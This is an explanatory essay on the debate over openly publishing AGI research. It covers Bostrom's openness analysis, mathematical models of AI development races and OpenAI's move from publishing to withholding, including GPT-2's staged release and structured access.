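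Hibbard's objection to the comparison with nuclear weapons partly succeeds. He pointed out that those weapons are useful only for killing and harming people, so society loses little by keeping their designs secret, but it could lose a great deal by restricting AI. He was also right that an elite might find AI easier than bombs to use for its own gain. But nobody in Alexander's parable used the Model T bomb to gain power. The world ended because so many people tried to build one, and Hibbard's point about elites gives no reason to think that kind of accident is less likely.

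### Sudden or gradual progress

By 2026, AI had not made anything like the jump Alexander described, from a cow's intelligence to superhuman ability within a month. Developers improved large language models through many releases over several years, while the public used them. This is close to what Hibbard and Goertzel predicted, although robots that can do general housework are still rare. Alexander's single scale of intelligence also fits the evidence poorly. His *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) describes AI as perhaps superhuman at hacking, but current systems are still worse than people at some other work.

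Gradual progress weakens the case against publishing today's models, because developers and governments have time to see what each generation can do. But it doesn't settle the original disagreement, because Hibbard and Goertzel both allowed that progress could become explosive after human-level AGI. A slow approach to that level is weak evidence about what happens next. The extra time also hasn't solved the control problem. Alexander wrote in 2026 that nobody knew how to align AI, or make it reliably pursue the goals people intend.

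### Ideas or computing power

In his early argument, Alexander treated an AGI as a set of plans that Dr. Amoral could run on his supercomputer. Hibbard replied that only a few institutions would have enough computing power. Events have mostly supported Hibbard on this question. Researchers have published the basic methods behind large language models, but only a few organisations can afford to train the most capable ones. Alexander was right that larger networks would bring large gains, but each increase in size has been very expensive.

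Alexander has since acknowledged this, explaining that he and other critics objected to OpenAI's plan before they understood how much computing power and training mattered. They had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone with a copy to become a leading developer. He now thinks that people with an open model can use it but not advance the frontier, and he has become neutral about open weights.

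His change of mind applies mainly to the danger that a downloader will build something much more powerful. People can still retrain published weights to help with crimes, and the need for computing power, which Hibbard pointed to, does little to prevent that. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so a barrier that keeps most groups out today may not do so in a few years.

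### Could one careful project stay ahead?

Secrecy would help most if a careful project could reach AGI well before its rivals. Hibbard wondered in 2008 whether SIAI planned to build a friendly AI that would take control of the world before governments could react or better-funded competitors could catch up. But according to Goertzel, SIAI's researchers were doing no practical AGI work in 2010. The institute, by then called MIRI, decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private, but it never became a leading AI developer.

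The companies that did take the lead have had close competitors. Alexander estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones, and have been for several years. Bostrom had described a similar pattern in military research, where a country may be unable to keep secrets well enough to stay more than about one generation ahead of its enemies, so developing weapons faster may only speed up both sides. The steady gap in AI is consistent with this, but rivals could also be making the same discoveries independently. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, another LessWrong post, argued that OpenAI was helping new competitors appear by sharing its results, and that some of them might care less about safety.

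How much a six-month lead matters depends on takeoff speed. In a hard takeoff lasting a few weeks, the leading project would finish before anyone else began, so its caution would matter a great deal. If progress stays gradual, open models will reach each dangerous ability soon after the closed ones. Alexander thinks that if the closed models are aligned, they will have six months to warn people, prepare for the danger and plan a response. Their developers would have to use some of that time for this work, with competitors only months behind.

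## Does sharing AGI research make a race more dangerous?

Sharing AGI research can make a race more dangerous by bringing developers so close together that none of them can slow down without losing. The effect depends a good deal on what they share. Published code and methods help developers who are behind catch up, while shared safety techniques can make it easier for everyone to be cautious. Mathematical models of AI races mostly support the concern about close competition, but their results differ on whether developers take more risks when they know how advanced their rivals are.

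### Good now, risky later

Bostrom first published his analysis as a technical report in 2016, soon after OpenAI was announced, and then in a journal a year later. He usually used "openness" to mean promptly releasing all relevant source code and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He thought nearly any increase in openness was good in the short term, because many people can use an algorithm at once and giving it away spreads the benefits at very little cost. He expected the gain to be small because so much AI research was already public.

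In the long run, openness might reduce investment, since a company cannot charge much for an idea that its competitors get free. But companies have other reasons to do open research. It keeps their staff skilled enough to use other people's discoveries, and it can increase demand for other things they sell, such as technical support. Bostrom concluded that a laboratory that chose to share more would probably speed up progress, but that a law or norm that made everyone share might speed it up or slow it down.

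His doubts concerned the period when somebody is about to build an AI at or above human level. Developers would then face the problem of making the AI do what they intend, which he called the control problem. There would also be the political problem of getting the people who control the AI to use it for the common good.

Suppose the leading developer needs six more months to build and test a control system after the rest of its AI works. If it is a year ahead, it can do this and still finish first, but if its rivals have the same code and are a month behind, a less careful one will overtake it. A less careful rival could also overtake it if the safe version of its AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Bostrom thought that a larger group of competitors would be more likely to include a careless one and would find it harder to agree on a pause.

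Openness might also bring advanced AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Safety research was already fairly open, so he expected it to gain less from extra openness than other AI research would. But he considered earlier arrival a weaker effect than the closer race, because he did not expect a little more openness to speed up progress much.

### Who would hold the power

Bostrom agreed with OpenAI's founders that openness makes it harder for one developer to monopolise AI. Who would benefit depends on whether computing power or ideas are scarce. If everyone has the algorithms but computing power is limited, influence goes to those who are already rich or powerful, including governments. If computing power is plentiful and only one idea is missing, a small group could win the race by combining that idea with published research. Today's largest models are closer to the first case because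 they are expensive to train, as Hibbard expected.

He was also skeptical of Altman's hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. Systems built from the same public code may share a flaw and could all fail together. Even AIs that balanced one another would not necessarily act in people's interests.

Openness also makes a "singleton" less likely. A singleton is a world with a single decision-making body at the highest level, whether a dictatorship or a democratic world government. Bostrom worried that some future technology might make attack much easier than defence, in which case a world of many independent powers could not prevent a catastrophe. He therefore judged the political effects of openness to be negative overall for human survival. This part of his case depends heavily on whether one fears such a catastrophe more than concentrated power. Hibbard, who distrusted small groups,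 could accept every step and still prefer the divided world.

### What to share, and for whose benefit

These arguments count against sharing code and scientific methods late in the race. Bostrom was much more favourable to sharing safety techniques. Outside criticism should help safety research more than other research, because a developer finds out quickly if its AI can't do a task but can wrongly believe for years that the AI is safe. Outsiders may also be more willing than employees to work on something that benefits everybody. But if a group is unusually careful, outside contributors could dilute its attention to safety.

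He favoured openness about goals because competitors who expect to share in the benefits of a project's success have less reason to put speed before safety. Joint ventures and shares in one another's companies could have the same effect.

He thought disclosing capabilities would have mixed effects. If developers say publicly what their systems can do and what they expect next, governments and the public have more time to prepare. A government can also see when to take control of a project, but rivals learn how close the race is.

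A developer could try to avoid the drawbacks of sharing by publishing its code early and stopping when AI becomes dangerous. Bostrom considered this possible, but it would undermine one of the main reasons for openness, because a developer that can stop sharing at any time has not credibly promised to share advanced AI.

Whether code and science should be shared also depends on how much future people count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if advanced AI could keep people alive for much longer, that many would miss the chance for each year it was delayed. On a rough calculation, someone who cared only about people alive today might accept up to one extra percentage point of extinction risk to get such an AI a year earlier. If openness saved only a month, the limit would be less than 0.1 points. So even for the present generation, the argument from speed is fairly weak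 if openness noticeably increases the danger. Someone who gave equal weight to all the people who might ever live would accept far less risk, because extinction would prevent all those future lives.

### A race between careful teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about close races into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and three quantities describe them:

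- **Capability** is how good a team is at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- **Safety**, written s, runs from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions. Each team chooses its own.
- **Enmity**, written e, is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e.

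A team's score is its capability minus its safety level s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only its safety level affects the risk. Differences in capability mostly decide the race when μ is large, but a weak team can win by dropping a few precautions when μ is small.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the gain from winning instead of losing is s × e. The cost comes in the cases where the team would have won anyway, because it is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster. That cost is ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

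s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1.

If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the risk is 80%. Each team is doing the best it can given what the others do, but they would all be better off if they could agree to be careful.

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two others. In one, each team knows only its own capability. In the other, everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

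| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

These percentages are useful for seeing which changes raise the risk and why, but they are not forecasts, since nobody has measured μ or e for real developers.

### Why knowledge can raise the risk

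When μ is 2 and enmity is 1, two teams that know nothing about their positions in the race take full precautions. Each has an even chance of winning, and cutting safety improves that chance too little to justify the danger. Once teams know their positions, some have more reason to take risks.

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. In this example it sets its safety at half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety of 0.2. That team wins only if its rival is even weaker, but if it does win, it will have dropped most of its precautions.

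When every team has full information, the danger comes from close races. If the leader has safety s and a capability advantage of Δ, the second-place team can win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. It will accept defeat if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the leader can set its safety no higher than Δ/e, capped at 1, without being overtaken. With enmity (e) at 1, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety of only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. A lead of 1 or more allows full precautions, but when μ is 2, three-quarters of two-team races are closer than that.

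When enmity is 0.5, the leader needs only half the lead to be equally safe. This is why, in the last row of the table, two teams are safer when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. A weak team that can see it is well behind has little reason to take risks.

AI developers in 2026 know something about their own and their rivals' capabilities, because they test their own systems constantly and can try rivals' released models. Armstrong and colleagues thought researchers in 2013 had almost no such knowledge, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. The realistic choice now is between keeping this knowledge private and sharing it, and neither is always more dangerous in their race model.

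### What published code would change

Sharing code narrows the differences in capability between teams, which has roughly the effect of a smaller μ in the model, and it lets more teams compete. But Armstrong and colleagues recommended sharing technologies and discoveries to build trust, which would reduce enmity.

The two teams that know nothing take full precautions when μ is 2 and enmity is 1. If sharing halves μ, the risk rises from zero to 50%. If it also halves enmity, the risk returns to zero. If the public code then brings in a third team, the risk rises to 33%. Whether sharing helps therefore depends on how much goodwill it creates, and there is little reason to expect much from simply posting code online. A formal agreement to share the profits might create more.

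Adding competitors can reduce the danger in the model, but only when the risk is already low. If each team knows only its own capability, with μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that does not need to take risks.

A more recent economic model supports the worry that more competitors make a race more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms spend more of them on speed, and AGI becomes more dangerous if it arrives. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that mergers, limits on resources or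 a cautious public project could help in some circumstances. Mergers, however, would concentrate power in the way Hibbard and Goertzel feared.

### When luck matters

In the original race model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. Their model has two states, and the chance that one of them wins depends on its lead in score:

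P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

In the model, m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and 88% if m is 20. When m is low, cutting safety adds little to a state's chance of winning, so both states are more careful.

Low decisiveness also changes the effect of information. In the main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, shared knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of a weak state learning that it is far behind outweighs the danger of two strong states learning that they are close. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge.

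Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in research and high near the end, when everyone knows what remains to be done. This fits Bostrom's view that openness becomes more dangerous late in the race, although their study examined knowledge of capabilities, not the release of code. Large language models fit neither stage neatly, because developers know that more computing power usually brings better models, but no company has yet turned a small lead into a lasting victory.

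The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give suggest that information about a rival's progress can either prevent a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had only 4. Accurate information might have prevented that race. But when the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed how close the two countries were in space technology, the United States sped up its own satellite programme. These cases help to explain the model, but they are weak evidence for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and the cases show more clearly how fast governments built the technology than how many precautions they dropped.

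### If the loser matters too

In the original model, only the winning team can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's safety and the loser's. Each team then bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness, so both take fewer precautions. In the two-team example with a 50% risk, giving both teams equal weight raises the risk to 75%.

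Basing the risk of disaster on the teams' average level of caution is closer to a world of open AGI, where many people can run the system, but it may still understate the danger. An average lets one team's caution make up for another's carelessness, which can't happen if a single failure is enough for disaster, as in the unilateralist's curse.

A single finishing line also makes winning seem very valuable. If progress stays gradual, several developers may have similar systems, and coming second may be a fairly small disadvantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines two countries and lets the size of the winner's advantage, W, vary. A country's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely. Pausing gives full safety, while racing reduces safety to 0.85.

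Suppose this means a 15% chance of a catastrophe that is worth 0 to both. If two evenly matched countries pause, each can expect a payoff of 1 − W/2. A country that raced alone and was certain to win could expect only 0.85. So if W is below 0.3, neither gains by racing, even without a treaty. But this result depends partly on how much safety a country must give up to win. A country that could secure victory by giving up 1% of its safety would be much more tempted to race.

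Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Eoghan Stafford and others in which a wider gap between rival states reduces the risk if they are moderately hostile but increases it if they are very hostile. Keeping research secret to preserve a lead could therefore increase the risk when the rivals are very hostile.

### Does safety always slow a team down?

Racing is so dangerous in these models because every precaution slows developers down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states explicitly that competitors who care about their relative power will choose too little safety if alignment slows the growth of capability. They would have no reason to skimp on safety if alignment didn't slow that growth.

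In a LessWrong discussion of the original model, *ai arms race*, a reader objected that teams may need some safety for their systems to be effective at all. This is partly right, because customers have little use for an AI that ignores their instructions, so companies have commercial reasons to make it obey. But companies have much less reason to prevent the kind of failure the race models are about, which is rare and would appear only after the AI had become very powerful.

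Shared techniques could also make safety less of a competitive disadvantage. If each unit of safety lowered a team's score by only half as much, equilibrium safety would double in the case where nobody knows any team's capability. With μ and enmity at 1, the risk would fall from 50% to zero for two teams and from 80% to 60% for five. Bostrom's advice to share safety techniques therefore holds even in a model whose other results about competition are pessimistic, as long as the techniques do not also make the AI much more capable.

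Safety research takes time as well as effort, but the original model leaves out time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time to study systems at each level of capability and draws researchers away from safety. A racing team may then be unable to make its system safe enough, however much effort it devotes to safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes learning over time but assumes that it proceeds at the same fixed rate for both competitors. A developer that shared its safety research could speed up everyone's learning, a benefit that neither this model nor the original includes.

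### Agreements and inspection

The teams in the original model can't make agreements or respond to what a rival does later. This may be the model's most important limit, because information is much more useful to people who can act on it. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the country behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Each side keeps the bargain because it would lose by breaking it. When the rewards of leadership are high, however, this works only if the leader's advantage is neither too small nor too large. The bargain uses sharing to slow a race, but it requires the leader to choose what it shares and with whom, which it can't do if it has already published everything.

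In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when competing firms would do this without a government forcing them. In their model, two firms develop AI and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. "Pacing" means developing AI no faster than safety allows.

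If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. For one set of figures in this middle range, the formulas give pacing a value of 0.40 per unit of current profit and racing about 0.345. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race regardless.

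Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that breaks the agreement can build up a lead before its rival notices. With the same figures and a constant level of risk, cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices immediately. As the delay grows, the value rises towards 0.417, which is more than pacing is worth. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from letting an outside evaluator track their unreleased systems. The evaluator could report on a firm's progress while its code and weights stay private.

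Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of teams' capabilities raises the risk, but in their model a team chooses its level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much risk it takes. Firms that can respond to each other can also use the information to check that the others are keeping an agreement. Openness about capabilities is therefore more valuable when there is an agreement to check and rivals still have time to respond to cheating, which they might not have near the end of a very fast takeoff.

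Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know where the safety limit is. Real developers do not, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even those who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. It adds that racing tends to make developers more secretive and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Developers would therefore do better to arrange inspections before the race becomes close, while they have less to hide.

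## How did AI developers move from publishing to withholding?

In 2015 OpenAI's founders promised to publish their research, but by 2023 the company would not reveal even the size of its newest language model. The founders had expected early on to share less as AI became more dangerous, but when the company stopped sharing, its chief scientist said the main reason was competition. In the years between, researchers proposed rules for deciding what to publish, and ways for outsiders to use or study a model without getting a copy.

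### The founders' promise and their emails

OpenAI introduced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit that would create value for everyone rather than for shareholders. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) reported that the founders were worried that commercial interests guided AI research at large companies even when those companies published papers. In another early statement, from when it had 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI promised not to keep information private "for private benefit", but it expected to set up formal processes in the long term for keeping some technology private on safety grounds.

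The founders were more doubtful about openness in private. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, emailed Musk, Altman and their co-founder Greg Brockman about Scott Alexander's essay "Should AI Be Open?". He accepted its main argument, that open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous developer in a hard takeoff, and concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science, to which Musk replied "Yup".

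OpenAI (2024) published this exchange after Musk sued the company for abandoning its mission. Its blog post ended the quotation just before a clause in which Sutskever said that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". VentureBeat printed the clause from the copies OpenAI had attached.

The email is good evidence that the safety concern was sincere, because Sutskever raised it privately, years before OpenAI had a product to protect. It also shows that the founders valued openness partly as a way to attract staff, much as Bostrom had suspected of AI companies in general. OpenAI chose which emails to publish, but the court case made others public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets. The earliest email, from May 2015, shows that the founders were thinking about competition before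 OpenAI existed. In it, Altman told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

### The need for money and the 2018 charter

Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million. In early 2017, according to OpenAI's 2024 account, the founders worked out how much computing power an AGI might need and realised that they would have to raise billions of dollars a year. Donors have given the non-profit far less, with under $45 million coming from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. In late 2017 Musk and the other founders agreed to create a for-profit company but could not agree on who would control it, and Musk left in February 2018.

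OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary the following year. According to The Fletcher School at Tufts University, Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024 in return for a share of future profits. Unlike donors, investors who expect profits may lose a great deal if other laboratories copy the work.

OpenAI published its charter in 2018, after its leaders had decided they needed a for-profit company and before they created one. OpenAI wrote that it still published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. This is close to what Bostrom had recommended. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. It did not mention commercial motives for withholding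 research, although it already had good reason to expect them.

### MIRI's secret research

MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, had no product to sell and went further. In November 2018 it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default" (MIRI, 2018). Results would stay inside the institute unless its staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

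MIRI's researchers were looking for clear ways to think about questions that nobody could yet state properly, such as how a program should assign probabilities to mathematical facts. They could not predict where the answers would lead, and MIRI illustrated the difficulty with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps an upper and a lower bound for every number in a calculation, so the user knows how large the rounding error might be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, and MIRI would want to publish an idea like that as widely as possible. Probability theory was central to the discovery of programs that can recognise a cat in a photograph, although it cannot do this by itself. A theory of how to align AI could turn out to resemble either example, and MIRI might need years to find out which.

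MIRI also believed secrecy helped its staff think. Researchers reported that when they expected to publish, they shied away from ideas that might help someone build more powerful AI. They said they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep discussions private. The institute doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-finished ideas anyway.

MIRI expected withholding its research to have substantial drawbacks. Recruitment would be harder, donors would see less of the work they were paying for, and outside scientists would offer less useful criticism. Other researchers might also waste time rediscovering what MIRI already knew. The benefits are harder to confirm, because the main evidence for them was the researchers' own impressions, and outsiders could not check whether the hidden work was dangerous or even any good. In 2020 MIRI's leaders wrote that this research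 had largely failed and that they would stop concentrating on it. It is unclear whether more outside criticism would have helped them see this sooner.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a neural network with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. Given a few sentences, it could often continue them for a page in fairly convincing English. On familiar subjects about half of its continuations were reasonable, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

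OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full GPT-2 model, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam or abuse. It released a technical paper, code for generating text and a version of the model less than a tenth of the size. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other laboratories could build their own version, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the implications of such models.

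In May OpenAI turned this into a policy called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and looking for harm after each one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) described the pauses as time to analyse risks and benefits. Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each version, how soon others were likely to publish something similar, and what people were already doing with the smaller model. It released the full model in November, about nine months after the announcement.

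| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of four institutions that received the full model early. The full model was more than twice the size of the version released before it but scored only 0.19 higher, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. In an earlier Cornell test, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had selected the best of GPT-2's articles for the test, as somebody running a disinformation campaign probably would.

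Another partner, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. Each version could produce propaganda for its ideology. This showed that extremists could use the model, but did not show that any had done so.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but warned that this was too low to rely on. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 1% of a million posts on a website, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both GPT-2's posts and people's. It would flag 9,500 posts by GPT-2 and 49,500 by people, so GPT-2 would have written only 16% of the flagged posts. At 99.9% accuracy, which OpenAI thought was the minimum for a practical detector, that share would be 91%.

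By November OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Few people had the largest model during those nine months, so the lack of evidence could mean either that the model was harmless or that the delay was working.

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the fear about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect. He still credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its strategy of releasing one level of AI after another so that society can adjust. The staged release of GPT-2, however, ended with the weights of every version online, whereas OpenAI has since kept most of its leading models on its own servers. It has also released some open-weight models.

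### The argument over GPT-2

Most AI researchers shared their trained models at the time, and many academics who worked on language disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only for attention. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, people who worked on AI policy were much more favourable. They welcomed a developer starting to work out norms for dangerous research, even if this model was not especially risky. The disagreement lasted into the summer, when MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers considered the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

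Journalists had tried the full model before the announcement, but academics could not. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, thought this was backwards. Newspapers ran alarming headlines, and independent researchers could not test whether the alarm was justified. OpenAI had published a short list of possible harms but had not properly assessed them. EFF wanted OpenAI to give academics full access and to consult people outside the company before deciding whether to release a model.

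EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of its policy as "responsible disclosure", which means reporting a software flaw privately and publishing it after it is fixed. In February OpenAI had set no date for full release, and no manufacturer could fix the public's willingness to believe fake news. The criticism was sound when EFF made it, but OpenAI partly answered it in May by giving the full model to outside researchers, and in November by publishing everything except the complete dataset and the training code.

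In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang argued that secrecy was the wrong defence against deceptive technologies, such as photo editing. People become harder to fool once they know that anyone can edit a photo, so he thought developers should make deceptive technologies as well known as possible. He distinguished these from destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, since knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from fallout. If OpenAI believed GPT-2 was an exception, he wrote, it should commit to a release date.

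His comparison with Photoshop fits a single fake that people have time to examine better than it fits spam, where a sender can profit even if almost everybody ignores the message. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, pointed out that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Public scepticism may also lead people to stop believing accurate reports.

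OpenAI's example influenced others for a while. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI initially held back the largest version of Grover, a similar model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a medium-sized version of its own model. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and it knew of no public release of a model of that size. But others released larger models during the autumn, and by November OpenAI was finishing its release schedule mainly to give future developers a complete example. An informal norm had delayed publication by months, roughly as OpenAI had said it could.

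### Norms for publication

In 2019 OpenAI began working on wider publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups. They wanted to give scientists questions to ask before publishing and possible ways to decide. In 2021 the Partnership recommended that researchers discuss the possible harms of their work, that laboratories consider those harms earlier in a project, and that conferences include them in peer review.

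This kind of review protects the public from harm that a researcher had not considered. Outsiders lose fairly little, because most papers would still appear. The review depends on researchers accepting some responsibility for what others do with their work. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) cites a survey in which only about half of those who study language technology thought they should accept it. No organisation had the authority to set a common standard, so a laboratory that disagreed with the recommendations could ignore them.

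Irene Solaiman had led the report on GPT-2's release at OpenAI and later joined Hugging Face. Her 2023 paper covers the whole system, including its data and documentation, and sets out six levels of access:

| Level | Example | What the developer can still control | What outside researchers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | DeepMind's Gopher | Everything | Read what the developer publishes |
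| Staged | GPT-2 in 2019 | When to take the next step | Study each version as it appears |
| Hosted | Midjourney | Requests, answers and accounts | Type requests and look at the results |
| API | GPT-3 | Requests, answers and accounts | Send requests from their own programs, and sometimes retrain the model remotely |
| Downloadable | Meta's OPT-175B | Any parts it withholds, such as data | Examine and change the model |
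| Fully open | BLOOM | Almost nothing | Examine the training data and code as well |

The levels in the table are less secure in practice than they appear. Stability AI released a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and planned to release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Outsiders can also work out some of what a developer withholds. The research group EleutherAI estimated the sizes of the GPT-3 models from test results it obtained through OpenAI's API (application programming interface), which lets other programs use the models over the internet.

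Solaiman compared releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that developers tended to be more closed after GPT-2. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly open, while more powerful ones, especially those from large companies, were mostly not open. Google and DeepMind were most likely to keep a system completely closed, while OpenAI was most likely to offer limited access. The pattern fits both explanations for secrecy, because the largest models were the riskiest to release and the most expensive to build.

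### Structured access

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it let approved customers use the model through an API but kept the weights private. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turned this arrangement into a general proposal. It argued that the debate about publication norms was too narrow, because developers can let people use a trained model in certain ways without giving them a file they can copy.

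Selective publication works well for facts, because a government can state how many warheads it has without describing their design. It works badly for instructions and software. Shevlane argued that a user either knows too little to use the technology at all, or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers encountered this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The chatbot could not produce replies as released, but users who found substitute code online had the full chatbot, including its offensive replies.

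Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls limit who can use the system and for what purposes. A developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could train it without medical texts, or refuse customers who plan to use it that way. Other controls stop users from changing or copying the system, since otherwise they could remove the restrictions. Laboratories that make DNA to order similarly check each order for dangerous sequences and never give customers the synthesis machine.

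Offering access to a model without releasing it protects the public against misuse that the developer can recognise, and it lets the developer correct its mistakes later. It is harder on outside researchers than on ordinary customers. The company can see what researchers are testing, change the model halfway through an experiment or close their account. Researchers also usually cannot examine the model's internal activity, which Soligo, Turner and colleagues were able to do when they traced harmful answers in Qwen. Shevlane suggested that developers could let academics run such tests remotely on a model that otherwise stays private. This would solve part of the problem if developers agreed to it.

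He also acknowledged the objection that structured access gives technology companies too much power, and replied that governments or other bodies could decide who gets access. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends a standard procedure for granting access to academics, perhaps run by an American public programme that provides computing for research. Without such a procedure, the best-connected universities would probably get the most access.

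Downloading a model does not remove every obstacle to using it either. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) compared two open-weight and two closed language models and found that similar practical questions applied to all four. People need suitable hardware, technical skill and a system good enough for their purpose. A small university that cannot run an open model might learn more by paying to query a closed one.

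### GPT-4

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a 98-page paper that gave much less detail about how it had built the model than the GPT-2 paper had. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, reported that the omissions included the model's size, its exact training data, the number of chips and the carbon footprint. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the AI company Nomic, wrote that OpenAI could no longer be considered open.

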